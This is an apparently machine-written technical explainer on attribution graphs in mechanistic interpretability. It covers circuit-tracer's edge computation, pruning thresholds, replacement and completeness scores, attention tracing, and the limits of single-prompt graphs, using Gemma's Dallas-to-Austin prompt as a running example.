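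Error nodes have no incoming edges because the software treats each error as a constant. If a Texas feature gets most of its input from error nodes, the graph can't show why it was active. Large error nodes are sometimes caused by a software bug. Decode Research's *Releases*, the version history of circuit-tracer, lists a January 2026 fix for a bug that had made error nodes too large in some graphs for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3. The bug affected skip transcoders, which add a linear connection from a layer's input to its output. Older graphs of this kind are worth generating again before anyone relies on them.

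An edge from a source s to a target t measures the source's direct contribution to the target. If the source is a feature, the edge is

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the source's activation on this prompt and w(s→t) is the virtual weight between the two. The weight is "virtual" because the model has no single connection with that value. For a per-layer transcoder, it is

w(s→t) = r_t · (J d_s)

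Here d_s is the source's output direction, the same d used to compute the promoted tokens on a feature page. The matrix J describes how the frozen model carries activations from the source's layer and token to the target's. The vector r_t is the target's row of W_enc, which determines what the target responds to. A cross-layer feature has a separate output direction for each layer it writes to, so its virtual weight is the sum of one such term for each of those layers before the target.

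J covers every route through the model that does not pass through another feature. If the source and target are at the same token, one of these routes is direct. If they are at different tokens, every route goes through at least one attention head, which multiplies the signal by its frozen attention weight. The graph therefore includes what attention carried from "Dallas" to "is", but not why the model attended to "Dallas".

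All the edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation, apart from any constant in the transcoder. Suppose a feature has two source features and an error node. One source has an activation of 2.0 and a virtual weight of 0.5, the other has an activation of 1.5 and a weight of −0.4, and the error node contributes 0.3. The target's pre-activation is then

h = (2.0 × 0.5) + (1.5 × −0.4) + 0.3 = 1.0 − 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.7

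If the feature's threshold is 0.5, its activation is 0.7. If the threshold is 0.9, the feature is inactive and has no node in the graph. An edge is an amount rather than a share of the total, so the first edge can be larger than the final 0.7.

The thresholds also limit what someone can predict from the edges. Suppose the target has a virtual weight of 2.0 to the output "Austin", so that it adds 1.4 to that logit. If the first source disappeared, multiplying along the path would give a fall of 1.0 × 2.0 = 2.0 in the logit. But the target's pre-activation would drop to −0.3, the feature would switch off, and the logit would fall by only 1.4. So even within the local replacement model, edges that account exactly for what happened on the prompt don't always predict the effect of changing a feature.

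### Computing the edges backward

One way to measure these effects is to switch off one source at a time and rerun the model. Hanna and colleagues note that some early work on feature circuits did this. It requires a separate run for every active feature, which takes a lot of compute even for small models.

Circuit-tracer instead works backward from the target, carrying r_t through the frozen model to get a vector at every earlier layer and token. Each vector gives the direction that would have raised the target's pre-activation if it had been added there. Multiplying these vectors by the sources' output directions and activations gives all the target's incoming edges at once. The backward pass skips the MLP layers, so an effect that passes through an intermediate feature appears in the graph as a path of two or more edges rather than as a direct edge.

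The software repeats this for every output node and for the feature nodes, so computation time grows with the number of active features, which increases with prompt length. By default, circuit-tracer includes at most 7,500 feature nodes and processes targets in batches of 256, or about 30 batches for the largest graphs. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes save time by starting at the output and, at each step, processing the features that influence it most, which completes the most important part of the graph first.

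### Choosing the output to explain

The edges into the output nodes depend on which next tokens the user wants to explain. By default, circuit-tracer takes the most likely tokens until they account for 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten. If one token has a 96% probability, for example, the graph has a single output node.

Gemma 2 2B's prediction is much less certain for the Dallas question. For a slightly reworded prompt, Hanna and colleagues report a probability of 44% for "Austin", followed by "not", "the", "Texas" and "Fort" at 8% or less. These five probabilities add up to about 65%. None of the next five tokens can be more likely than "Fort", at 3.6%, so the top ten add up to at most 83% and the graph would have ten output nodes. Several of these nodes have little to do with state capitals, and the graph will show features that lead to "not" or "the" alongside those that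 lead to "Austin".

Since version 0.4.0, from February 2026, circuit-tracer has let users compute a graph for any token they choose, or for the difference between two tokens' logits. A graph for "Austin" alone includes everything that made "Austin" more likely, such as features that promote place names in general. A graph for "Austin" minus "Texas" explains why the model gave "Austin" a higher logit than "Texas". A place-name feature that adds 2.0 to both logits has an edge weight of zero in this graph, while a feature for capitals that adds 1.5 to "Austin" and 0.2 to "Texas" has an edge weight of 1.3.

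The two graphs can rank the same features quite differently, and both can be correct. Anyone who claims a feature was important for the answer should therefore say which quantity the graph was computed to explain. For the claim that the model "reasons through Texas", a good choice would be the difference between "Austin" and another state's capital, such as "Sacramento", because features that promote capitals in general would mostly cancel out.

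### Same output, possibly different steps

The local replacement model always gives the same output as the original, so this agreement is not evidence that the graph is right. If a set of transcoders were so bad that none of its features ever activated, every estimate would be zero (ignoring constants), and the error terms would equal the MLP layers' true outputs. The local model would still answer "Austin" with the same probability, but its graph would contain only tokens, error nodes and outputs.

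Small error nodes are some evidence that the replacement model works by the same steps as the original, but they don't prove it. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a transcoder could reproduce a layer's outputs perfectly on its training text and still have learned a different function, which would give different outputs on unusual inputs. They use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for how closely the replacement model's steps match the original's. Testing it requires changing features in the original model and comparing the effects with those the replacement model predicts.

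One of their examples shows how much two local models can differ even when both give the original's output exactly. They gave the 18-layer model the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which it should complete with "Denmark". With per-layer transcoders, the graph has a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, as well as Copenhagen and Denmark features that strengthen each other from layer to layer. With cross-layer transcoders, the repeated Copenhagen features collapse into features in layer 1, and the mutual strengthening disappears. If the strengthening really happens in the original model, the cross-layer graph is easier to read but shows the wrong steps.

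*The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, an August 2025 report by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and other researchers at several organisations, describes a similar problem with addition. Other research suggests that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry, but attribution graphs for addition contain features for particular combinations of digits, like the 6 + 9 feature. The report suggests that transcoders may "shatter" geometric structures like the helix because they are trained to preserve information but not its geometry. A graph could then describe each sum accurately but miss the general method. The report calls attribution graphs "execution traces" because a graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but doesn't directly show how it adds numbers in general.

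The same researchers also tried to make the replacement model's outputs more accurate. They trained a set of GPT-2 transcoders further to match the original model's next-token probabilities, which reduced the KL divergence, a measure of the gap between the two sets of probabilities, from 0.33 to 0.20. But the share of the graphs' influence that they could trace back to the prompt without passing through error nodes fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. The researchers suspect that a different training setup might have avoided this drop, but the experiment shows that a closer match in outputs doesn't always produce a more complete graph.

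### The viewer and its limits

The graph opens in an interactive viewer, which Anthropic designed and Neuronpedia adapted. The main pane shows the whole pruned graph, with the prompt's tokens along the bottom and the outputs at the top. Each node is a dot placed above its token, at the height of its layer. Clicking a dot opens a list in a second pane of the nodes that contribute most to it and those it contributes to most. A third pane shows the material from the feature page and lets the user write a new label.

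The fourth pane holds the subgraph, a smaller diagram of the nodes the user has pinned. Users can group and name these nodes, which is how the sender's graph came to have a group called "Texas". People usually show the subgraph in a paper or post, so readers see nodes, groups and names that a person chose. To check the subgraph, a reader can click on a "Texas" node and see whether its strongest inputs and outputs in the second pane are also in the subgraph.

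Since November 2025, Neuronpedia users have been able to "remix" a graph by editing the prompt and generating a new graph or, for Gemma 2 2B, by switching between per-layer and cross-layer transcoders (Neuronpedia, *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*). Lin and colleagues explain that in the Qwen graphs with attention nodes, which appear as triangles, the second pane also lists the pairs of features that made the model attend from one token to another.

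Researchers can also upload graphs to Neuronpedia that they made with software other than circuit-tracer or for other models, provided the file has the right format. Lin's examples are a GPT-2 Small graph from Goodfire and a graph for a small four-layer model from the research group EleutherAI. Neuronpedia's validator checks the file's format, but a correctly formatted graph could still contain wrong numbers.

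The website can generate graphs for only some of the models it hosts, and it limits prompt length. When Lin announced support for Qwen3-4B in August 2025, the limit was 64 tokens, which is enough for the Dallas question but not for most chatbot conversations. In *Introducing*, Lin (2026) presented a faster engine that now runs the site's circuit tracing and allows longer prompts, but did not give a new maximum.

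People who need more than the website offers can run circuit-tracer themselves. Hanna and colleagues recommend a graphics card with at least 15 gigabytes of memory for Gemma 2 2B and up to 40 for larger models. Long prompts are still difficult, because each extra token adds active features. Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, too many to read.

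## Pruning the graph and measuring what is left

Attribution graphs get large because the number of possible edges grows with the square of the number of active features, so a prompt twice as long can have about four times as many edges. Ameisen and colleagues report that a small part of the graph usually accounts for most of the important paths from prompt to output. The software therefore prunes the graph before displaying it, removing the nodes and edges that matter least to the output.

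### Ranking nodes by influence

A node can matter to the output without a large direct edge to it. A Dallas feature, for example, might affect "Austin" mostly by activating Texas features. The ranking must therefore count indirect paths as well as direct edges.

The software first replaces every edge weight with its absolute value, so −0.3 becomes 0.3. It then divides the edges into each node by their sum, which turns them from amounts into shares that add up to 1. The matrix A holds these shares, with a row for each target and a column for each source. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. A² contains the combined strength of all two-step paths between each pair of nodes, A³ does the same for three-step paths, and so on. Adding up all the powers gives the influence matrix:

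B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Here I is the identity matrix. An attribution graph has no loops, so the powers of A eventually reach zero, and the expression on the right gives the whole sum with one matrix inversion.

Suppose an output receives 0.6 from feature 1, −0.3 from feature 2 and 0.1 from an error node. Feature 1 gets 80% of its input from the prompt's tokens and feature 2 gets 50%, with the rest coming from error. (A real graph has an error node for each layer and token, but one is enough here.) The influence of each node on the output is then:

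| Source | Direct (A) | Two steps (A²) | Total (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Feature 2 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Tokens | 0 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Error | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

The tokens have no direct edge to the output, but their influence through the two features is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.63.

If a graph has several outputs, the software averages a node's influence over them, weighted by each output's probability. In the Dallas graph, influence on "Austin" therefore counts about twelve times as much as influence on "Fort".

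To check whether this ranking holds in the original model, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in turn on 20 prompts and measured how much the output probabilities changed. Influence predicted the changes better than a feature's direct edge to the output, and both predicted them better than the feature's activation.

An influential feature doesn't necessarily carry the concept that a claim is about. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, tried to switch Gemma 2 2B's answer from one state capital to another by weakening features for the first state and strengthening features for the second. This worked for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs of states when they chose the features by concept, and for 4.2% when they chose the most influential features with the same total influence.

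### The two thresholds

The software prunes nodes by keeping the highest-ranked ones until they account for a chosen share of the total influence, by default 80%. In the example, the four influences add up to 1.90, which is more than 1 because a path counts toward every node along it. The tokens, feature 1 and the error node account for 84% of that total, so the default threshold removes feature 2.

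The software then recalculates the shares among the remaining nodes and scores each edge by multiplying its share by the influence of its target. If the target is an output, it uses the output's probability instead of its influence. It keeps the highest-scoring edges that together account for 98% of the total score.

With these defaults, Ameisen and colleagues typically keep about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. That can still leave hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Birardi and Paulo cite a report that an experienced researcher needs about two hours to read one graph.

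Ameisen and colleagues describe their thresholds, 80% and 98%, as arbitrary. They picked them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graphs small enough to read. The same thresholds are now the defaults in circuit-tracer and appear in later research, including *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a study of whether models plan ahead. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) also uses them, but for graphs of an image-generating model, where pruning removes only a little over half of the nodes and nine-tenths of the edges. A reader therefore can't tell from the thresholds alone how much of a graph was removed.

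Circuit-tracer also limits a graph to 7,500 feature nodes before pruning it, so no pruning threshold can bring back a feature that the limit excluded. It then prunes the graph before writing the files for the viewer. A reader who adjusts the viewer's filter can therefore hide more nodes, but has to generate the graph again to recover those already removed.

### Replacement and completeness scores

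Two scores measure how much of a graph's influence passes through readable nodes rather than error nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens without passing through an error node. In the example, it is 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.37) = 0.63.

The completeness score considers one step at a time. For every node with incoming edges, it takes the share of the input that comes from tokens or features. It then averages these shares, weighting each node by its influence on the output and giving the output itself a weight of 1:

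completeness = (1 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.6 + 0.3) = 1.53 / 1.9 ≈ 0.81

Completeness partly counts a path that readable nodes explain only in part, so it is usually higher than the replacement score. In a chain where every node gets 90% of its input from the previous node and 10% from error, completeness is 0.9 at any length, but the replacement score is 0.73 after three steps and 0.48 after seven. This is one reason to expect lower replacement scores from per-layer transcoders, whose graphs have longer paths.

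To measure the effect of pruning, Ameisen and colleagues count the removed nodes as error. Without feature 2, the output in the example gets 0.6 from feature 1 and 0.4 from error. The replacement score falls to 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and completeness falls to about 0.68. If the software instead deleted feature 2 and recalculated the shares, the replacement score would rise to 0.69 even though the graph had lost a feature.

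Feature 2 had an edge of −0.3, so it made the output less likely. Taking absolute values hid this, and the drop from 0.63 to 0.48 makes the feature look as if it helped to produce the output. A high score means that the readable nodes account for much of the influence in both directions, and only the original signed edges show the direction of a node's effect. Absolute values can also exaggerate a node's importance. If a feature reaches the output by one path of +0.3 and another of −0.3, its net effect is zero but its influence is 0.6.

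Other ways of handling signs give different scores for the same graph. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative weights to zero. Feature 2 then has no influence, and the replacement score is 0.69 with or without it. In their August 2025 report, Lindsey and colleagues add a pruned node's contribution to the error node before taking absolute values. If the error node in the example is at the same layer and token as feature 2, −0.3 and 0.1 combine to −0.2, and the score after pruning is 0.60 instead of 0.48. Scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if both use the same method for signs and pruned nodes.

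Mazur and colleagues keep the signs of contributions when they check their pruned graphs. For each feature, they measure how far the sum of the remaining contributions is from the original total. Pruning increased the average error by about four percentage points. However, their graphs merge each feature's nodes from all positions in the image, which can hide a positive contribution in one place that cancels a negative one elsewhere.

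The scores also apply to the small diagrams that people make by pinning nodes. Birardi and Paulo report that the annotated Dallas subgraph featured on Neuronpedia, with 21 features in five named groups, has a completeness score of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30. The replacement score means that about 70% of the influence on the output passes at some point through something that isn't in the diagram. Their automatic method put 458 features into eight groups and scored 0.83 and 0.53, but one would expect higher scores with that many more features.

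A low score doesn't necessarily mean a subgraph is flawed. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't score theirs, because they often leave out features that are necessary but uninteresting, such as those that recognize a math problem. Still, with a score of 0.30, the sender of the Dallas link could use the diagram to support the claim that some of the influence on "Austin" runs through Texas features, but not that this is the main way the model gets the answer.

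### One prompt at four thresholds

Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym, at four different node thresholds:

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

The first cuts remove many nodes with little loss of completeness, and the default setting already prunes beyond them. Going from 0.95 to 0.9 removes 99 nodes and lowers completeness by only 0.04, while going from 0.8 to 0.7 removes 28 nodes and lowers it by 0.12, about ten times as much per node.

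The model, prompt and transcoders are the same in every row, so the threshold alone determines whether the mechanism seems to have 27 parts or 236. A claim that the model does something "with a few dozen features" therefore partly reflects the choice of threshold.

In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) pruned graphs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B at several settings and counted how many settings kept each edge. With three settings, 2.5% of the edges that appeared in any version were in all three, and 73% were in only one. These numbers are less alarming than they seem because each setting was looser than the one before on both thresholds. The 2.5% is therefore the strictest graph, and the 73% is what the loosest setting added.

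A second, more informative test used nine settings. Some kept few nodes but nearly all the edges between them, and others kept many nodes but fewer edges. On average, two versions of the same graph shared only about a third of their combined edges. For Gemma, the edges found in all nine versions still carried about 81% of the total edge weight.

Parekh also tested nodes from these shared edges on 20 prompts by giving them the values they had on a prompt with a different answer. This moved the output toward that answer almost three times as far as doing the same to an equal number of random nodes. Edges that remain under many settings therefore seem to be a good place to start, at least for short factual prompts. But all nine versions come from one attribution graph, so an error in that graph can appear in all nine.

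Other methods of finding circuits have similar problems. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) examines circuits made of whole model components rather than features. For a Llama model on a number-comparison task, changing how the method altered activations and combined results across examples produced a circuit that barely overlapped with the original (0.086, where 1 means identical).

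A claim about a mechanism should therefore hold at several pruning thresholds. For the Dallas graph, the path from the Texas features to "Austin" should remain at a threshold of 0.7. At 0.95, the sender should look for evidence against the claim, such as paths from "Dallas" to "Austin" that avoid the Texas features and were too weak to appear at lower thresholds.

### Features below the cutoff

If no direct path between the two cities appears at the default setting, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use one. Suppose the Texas route goes through one feature with 10% of the total influence, while the direct association is spread over twenty features with 0.5% each. Both have the same combined influence, but pruning ranks nodes individually and could remove all twenty.

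Features can also matter more together than their separate effects suggest. If a later feature has a threshold of 0.5 and two sources each add 0.4 to it, either source alone leaves it inactive, but both together activate it. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate*, measure this as

synergy = M(b and c) − M(b) − M(c)

where M is how much of the model's original behavior returns when only the features in brackets are restored. They looked for synergy between features near the cutoff and ones that had already made it into the circuit, and moved features up the ranking if they had a lot of it.

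On prompts where Gemma 2 2B must predict which of two people receives something, this improved the smallest circuits. With 50 feature nodes per prompt, the KL divergence from the original model's output fell from 0.91 to 0.82. With 200 nodes, it stayed at 0.52. The features that ordinary pruning wrongly drops therefore seem to matter most in very small graphs, which are also the easiest to read.

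Chen and colleagues also measured how much of the model's preference for the right name remained when they kept only the selected features. With 200 nodes, an average of 55% remained for Gemma and 43% for Llama 3.2 1B, with large differences between prompts. A graph of that size is already tedious to read, yet it can miss about half of the behavior it is supposed to explain.

### Sparser transcoders or more pruning

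Training transcoders with fewer active features also produces smaller graphs, which leaves less to prune. Lindsey and colleagues trained transcoders with different numbers of active features and pruned their graphs by different amounts. For a given final size, combining sparser transcoders with pruning gave the best replacement score. Unpruned graphs from very sparse transcoders scored worse, as did heavily pruned graphs from transcoders with too many active features.

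They estimate that transcoders should have about five to ten times as many active features as the final graph. For a graph with ten features per token, the transcoder should therefore have 50 to 100 active per token. A likely reason is that transcoders are trained to learn features that are useful across all kinds of text, whereas pruning can keep only those that matter for a single output.

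## Checking for what the graph cannot show

Raising the pruning threshold restores weak nodes, but not parts of the computation that were never in the graph. The software freezes the attention patterns before it calculates any edges, treats whatever the transcoders missed as a constant, and creates nodes only for features that were active on the prompt. So even a graph with a high replacement score can leave out the step that a claim is about.

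### Why the model attended where it did

Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and the model completed it with "Sally". In the attribution graph, strong edges run from features at the first "Sally" to "say Sally" features and to the output. The graph shows that the model copied the name, but not why it copied that word rather than another.

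Research on simpler models suggests an answer. Some attention heads, called induction heads, attend to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Here, such a head would attend from the second "Aunt" to "Sally", which followed the first. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph is in a sense a step backward, because older methods could explain this behavior in a two-layer model.

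An attention head matches a query from the current token against a key from each earlier token to determine how much to attend to each, then copies information from the tokens it attends to. An attribution graph includes the copying but not the matching, so a word that matters only because it changes where the model attends appears to have almost no effect. For example, when Haiku completes the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", "National" has very little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects attention.

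The gap is more serious in a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B", and in the graph, that answer traces back to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". A model that always chose the second option could produce much the same graph.

A reader should suspect this problem when the answer already appears in the prompt and a short path in the graph leads from there to the output, while the words that determine the right answer have little influence. Reordering the options is a simple check. If the new graph is the same except that "C" has replaced "B", it doesn't explain the choice. The Dallas prompt is less prone to this problem because it doesn't contain "Austin".

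### Tracing attention back to features

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, presented a way to fill this gap. A head's attention score for two tokens, before the model converts scores into attention weights, is

score = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k

where x_q and x_k are the activations at the query and key tokens and W_QK is a fixed matrix for that head. An SAE can write each set of activations as a sum of features, with strengths a and directions v. The score then becomes a sum over pairs of features, one from each token, plus terms for constants and errors:

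score = Σ a_i a_j (v_iᵀ W_QK v_j) + …

Suppose a query feature has a strength of 2.0, a key feature has a strength of 3.0, and the term in brackets is 0.5. The pair adds 2.0 × 3.0 × 0.5 = 3.0 to the score. If either feature were inactive, the pair would add nothing.

The researchers also needed to know which heads carried each edge, which is hard in an ordinary attribution graph because the number of routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. They used SAEs at every layer and drew edges only between neighbouring layers, so that no edge passes through a chain of heads. The drawback is that effects through MLP layers, which are linear with transcoders, become nonlinear and may hold only for the exact prompt.

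On the Aunt Sally prompt, the heads that copied "Sally" attended to it partly because it was a name and partly because it was the name of an aunt or uncle. Earlier heads had moved the information about "Aunt" to the "Sally" token. To test this, Kamath and colleagues weakened the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally", but only where the selected heads used them to set attention. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. They had to change roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads, probably because other heads compensated. When they froze the other heads' attention patterns, changing fewer than half as many heads was enough.

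For the question about the war, the relevant heads attended to tokens where "correct answer" features were active, especially when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers confirmed this by weakening those features on option B and strengthening them on A or C. They could only partly explain how the model identified 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid some of the inputs to those features.

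Another of their examples shows how an ordinary graph could support the wrong explanation. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when the color is red. The researchers found no clear evidence for the obvious explanation, that the model works out that bananas are yellow and then compares the two colors. In both cases, the path led back to fairly generic features at "banana", which didn't clearly explain why the answers differed. One set of attention heads carried the edge when the color fitted the fruit, and another set did when it didn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads was enough to flip the answer from "Yes" to "No". An ordinary attribution graph adds all heads together, so it would hide this difference.

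The method explains the attention score for one pair of tokens, but how much a head attends to a token also depends on the scores of the other tokens. A head may attend to "1945" partly because something lowered the scores of the other years, and researchers still have to look for such effects by hand.

The names researchers give to heads need the same caution as feature labels. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) looked at where the head that selected the answer "B" was most active in ordinary text. None of its top examples were multiple-choice questions. The researchers' best guess is that the head helps the model repeat whatever content the context has marked as relevant, but they aren't fully convinced.

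### Attention in open tools

As of late 2026, open tools support attention tracing for very few models. The OpenMOSS graphs on Neuronpedia cover only Qwen3-1.7B. In these graphs, Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention) replaces the model's attention layers. He, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed Lorsa, described in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, to split attention into thousands of simpler heads, only a few of which are active at a time. Each head writes in a single direction, so it can have its own page of examples, much like a feature. These pages also show the attention pattern behind each example, as Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes.

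Replacing attention can also add errors. Kamath and colleagues tried a different replacement for attention layers and found that errors built up until error nodes dominated the graph. The error nodes in the Qwen graphs are therefore worth checking along with the new attention nodes. Lin and colleagues show a version of the Dallas graph with these attention nodes, but it is evidence about Qwen, not about the Gemma model in the sender's link.

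Other open software still freezes attention. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), a library for training cross-layer transcoders, lists attention tracing as future work. In November 2026, Neuronpedia's menu still listed April as the date of the latest Circuit Tracer update.

For other models, a user can look for the relevant heads separately. The attention pages that Lin and Chanin describe include a finder that ranks heads by measures such as an induction score, which is a head's average attention to tokens that fit the induction pattern. If the strongest induction heads attend from the second "Aunt" to "Sally", they are good candidates for the missing step. The user still has to change them in the running model to show that they matter.

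One could also simplify the model itself. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) trained existing models further so that most attention connections became exactly zero. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its connections and OLMo 7B kept 0.44%, with only a slight loss in prediction accuracy. Fewer heads then contributed to each edge, so those heads were easier to identify. But a graph of the retrained model may not apply to the original, which might reach the same answer differently.

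### Graphs full of errors

Ameisen and colleagues also gave Haiku a request, in garbled spelling such as "TAhT SEaRChEs fOS", for a program that steals passwords. Haiku refused, and features related to refusal were active at the start of its reply. But almost all the nodes at the garbled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features. This is probably because the transcoders were trained on little text of this kind.

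The replacement score doesn't always expose this problem, because it is one number for the whole graph. The same score could come from small errors spread over every token or from large errors at the few tokens that matter. A reader should therefore open the features the claim depends on and look at their strongest inputs. Lindsey and colleagues report that in many cases there are too many error nodes to trace the important circuits.

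A different set of transcoders sometimes helps. For one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a replacement score of 0.61 with ten million cross-layer features and 0.37 with the same number of per-layer features. The sender could regenerate the Dallas graph with a cross-layer set instead of the per-layer one. There is also some reason to doubt the per-layer set. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of research on sparse features, says that Google DeepMind's own release reported that its transcoders performed worse than SAEs trained on MLP outputs in all six layers it compared.

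If the prompt is unusual, the transcoders may need training on similar material. For *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained new transcoders on a mixture of text, captioned images and questions about images so they could trace how Gemma 3 4B answers such questions. Training new transcoders is now practical for small models. With CLT-Forge, training cross-layer transcoders with about a million features for Llama 3.2 1B took 17 hours on eight H100 chips.

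A much easier check is to rewrite the prompt in ordinary spelling and make a second graph. If the refusal in that graph traces back to features for malware or stolen passwords, this suggests that the same may have happened with the garbled prompt, but the model could recognize the two requests in different ways. Without better evidence, a claim about the garbled prompt should begin at the first readable node in its graph. That graph can support "these features contributed to the refusal", but not "the model refused because it recognized a request for malware".

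### Features that stayed off

Anthropic's researchers found "can't answer" features in Haiku while studying hallucinations. Features for well-known people suppress these features, so the model answers when asked about Michael Jordan. An unfamiliar name leaves the "can't answer" features active.

A standard graph of the Jordan prompt does not show the suppression. Suppose a "can't answer" feature receives 1.2 from features for questions in general and −1.5 from a feature for a known person. Its pre-activation is −0.3, so it is inactive and has no node. The graph also omits the −1.5 edge, which may be why the model answered. Someone studying a hallucination needs this information because they often want to know why the model failed to say that it didn't know.

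This omission can undermine any claim about why a model did not do something, such as refuse, express doubt or choose the more obvious answer. Researchers usually address this by comparing two prompts that differ in one respect. Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about the unknown "Michael Batkin", and looked at features that were active on at least one prompt of each pair. The "can't answer" features appear in the Batkin graph. A researcher can then add them to the Jordan graph as targets and calculate what kept them inactive.

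On Neuronpedia, a user can make the second graph by changing the name in the prompt, then compare the active features in the two graphs. Apart from the name, the prompts should have the same wording and, if possible, the same number of tokens. Otherwise many features will differ for reasons unrelated to the question.

Comparing graphs finds only the features that the second prompt turns on. If a model refuses neither request in a pair, the suppressed refusal features may be missing from both graphs. Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching for inactive features that would become active if a single other feature were switched off. This would depend less on guessing the right pair. Anthropic also used contrasting prompts in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 to identify groups of relevant features, but reports that studying whole transcripts through SAE features remains unwieldy.

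### Curves broken into separate features

Attribution graphs sometimes miss a structure because the transcoder has split it into separate features. Addition is the clearest example. The graphs show features for particular pairs of digits, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark found evidence that language models represent numbers as a helix.

To see how one rule could replace many combinations, imagine the last digits arranged in a circle, with 36 degrees between neighbours. The digit 6 is then at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. Adding the angles gives 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180, and 180 degrees is the position of 5. The same rule gives the last digit of every sum, without a separate entry for 6 + 9. (A helix also has a direction along its length, which can represent the size of the number.)

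A transcoder could reproduce this rule's output without learning the rule. Each feature is active only when its input passes a threshold, so it tends to cover one stretch of a curve. With enough features, the transcoder can accurately cover the whole curve, but the graph does not show that these features are parts of the same curve.

Evidence for a helix comes from many numbers considered together, so it can support a claim about how the model represents numbers in general. Showing that the model calculates with this curve also requires experiments that move activations along it and check the answers. The attribution graph shows only that, on one sum, a feature such as 6 + 9 was active and contributed a certain amount to the answer in the local replacement model. It doesn't show that the original model stores a table of digit pairs. The helix and the digit-pair features could both be correct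 descriptions, with the features approximating small parts of one continuous calculation.

Anthropic's October 2025 paper *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* found geometric structure behind a model's performance on a counting task. Readers should suspect such structure when a graph about an ordered or repeating quantity, such as numbers, dates or positions in a line, contains many similar features that each cover a narrow range.

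In such cases it helps to run the model on the full range of values and collect the activations at one layer. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, can then show whether the activations form a curve. Luger and colleagues use it to study attention heads but treat its plots only as a source of hypotheses, since the directions with the most variation may not be the ones that affect the model's behavior.

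### From one prompt to many

Even if the Dallas graph had none of these problems, it would record only one run of the model. It could support the claim that Gemma "reasons through Texas" on this prompt, but the much broader claim that Gemma finds state capitals by first identifying the state needs evidence from many prompts.

Combining graphs from different prompts is difficult. Each node belongs to one token position, so rewording the question can move "Dallas" from the ninth position to the fourth, and the nodes no longer line up. Different prompts can also activate different features for what a person would call the same concept. Edge weights vary too, because they depend on how active the source node was and, for edges between tokens, on the attention pattern. If a feature raises the right answer's logit by 1.0 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1.0 on the others, its average effect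 is zero even though it changed the logit on every prompt.

Researchers can instead study the connections themselves. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) showed how to separate the part of a circuit that depends on the input from the part that doesn't. Ameisen and colleagues used weights that don't depend on the prompt to find that features for numbers ending in 5 receive input from features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. For most other subjects, they found the weights hard to interpret. Many weights are interference, which connects features without reflecting a useful step. Keeping only connections between features that are often active together would remove much of this interference, but it would also remove the connections by which one feature keeps another inactive. The weights also leave out effects that travel through attention.

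Research in 2026 has mostly tried to combine results from separate prompts. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) varies the wording of a single fact and adds up each feature's scores over all token positions, so that the positions no longer have to match. It scales the scores within each prompt and discards features whose effect changes direction from one prompt to another. It then combines the scores Φ from m prompts as

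pooled score = [(Φ₁^ρ + … + Φ_m^ρ) / m]^(1/ρ)

The choice of ρ determines which features count as important. Suppose one feature scores 1 on each of four prompts, while another scores 4 on one prompt and 0 on the rest. Both have an ordinary average of 1. With ρ = ½, their pooled scores are 1 and 0.25, so the method favors features that recur across prompts. With ρ = 2, the scores are 1 and 2, so it favors features with a strong effect on a single prompt. For a claim about a general mechanism, ρ = ½ is usually more relevant.

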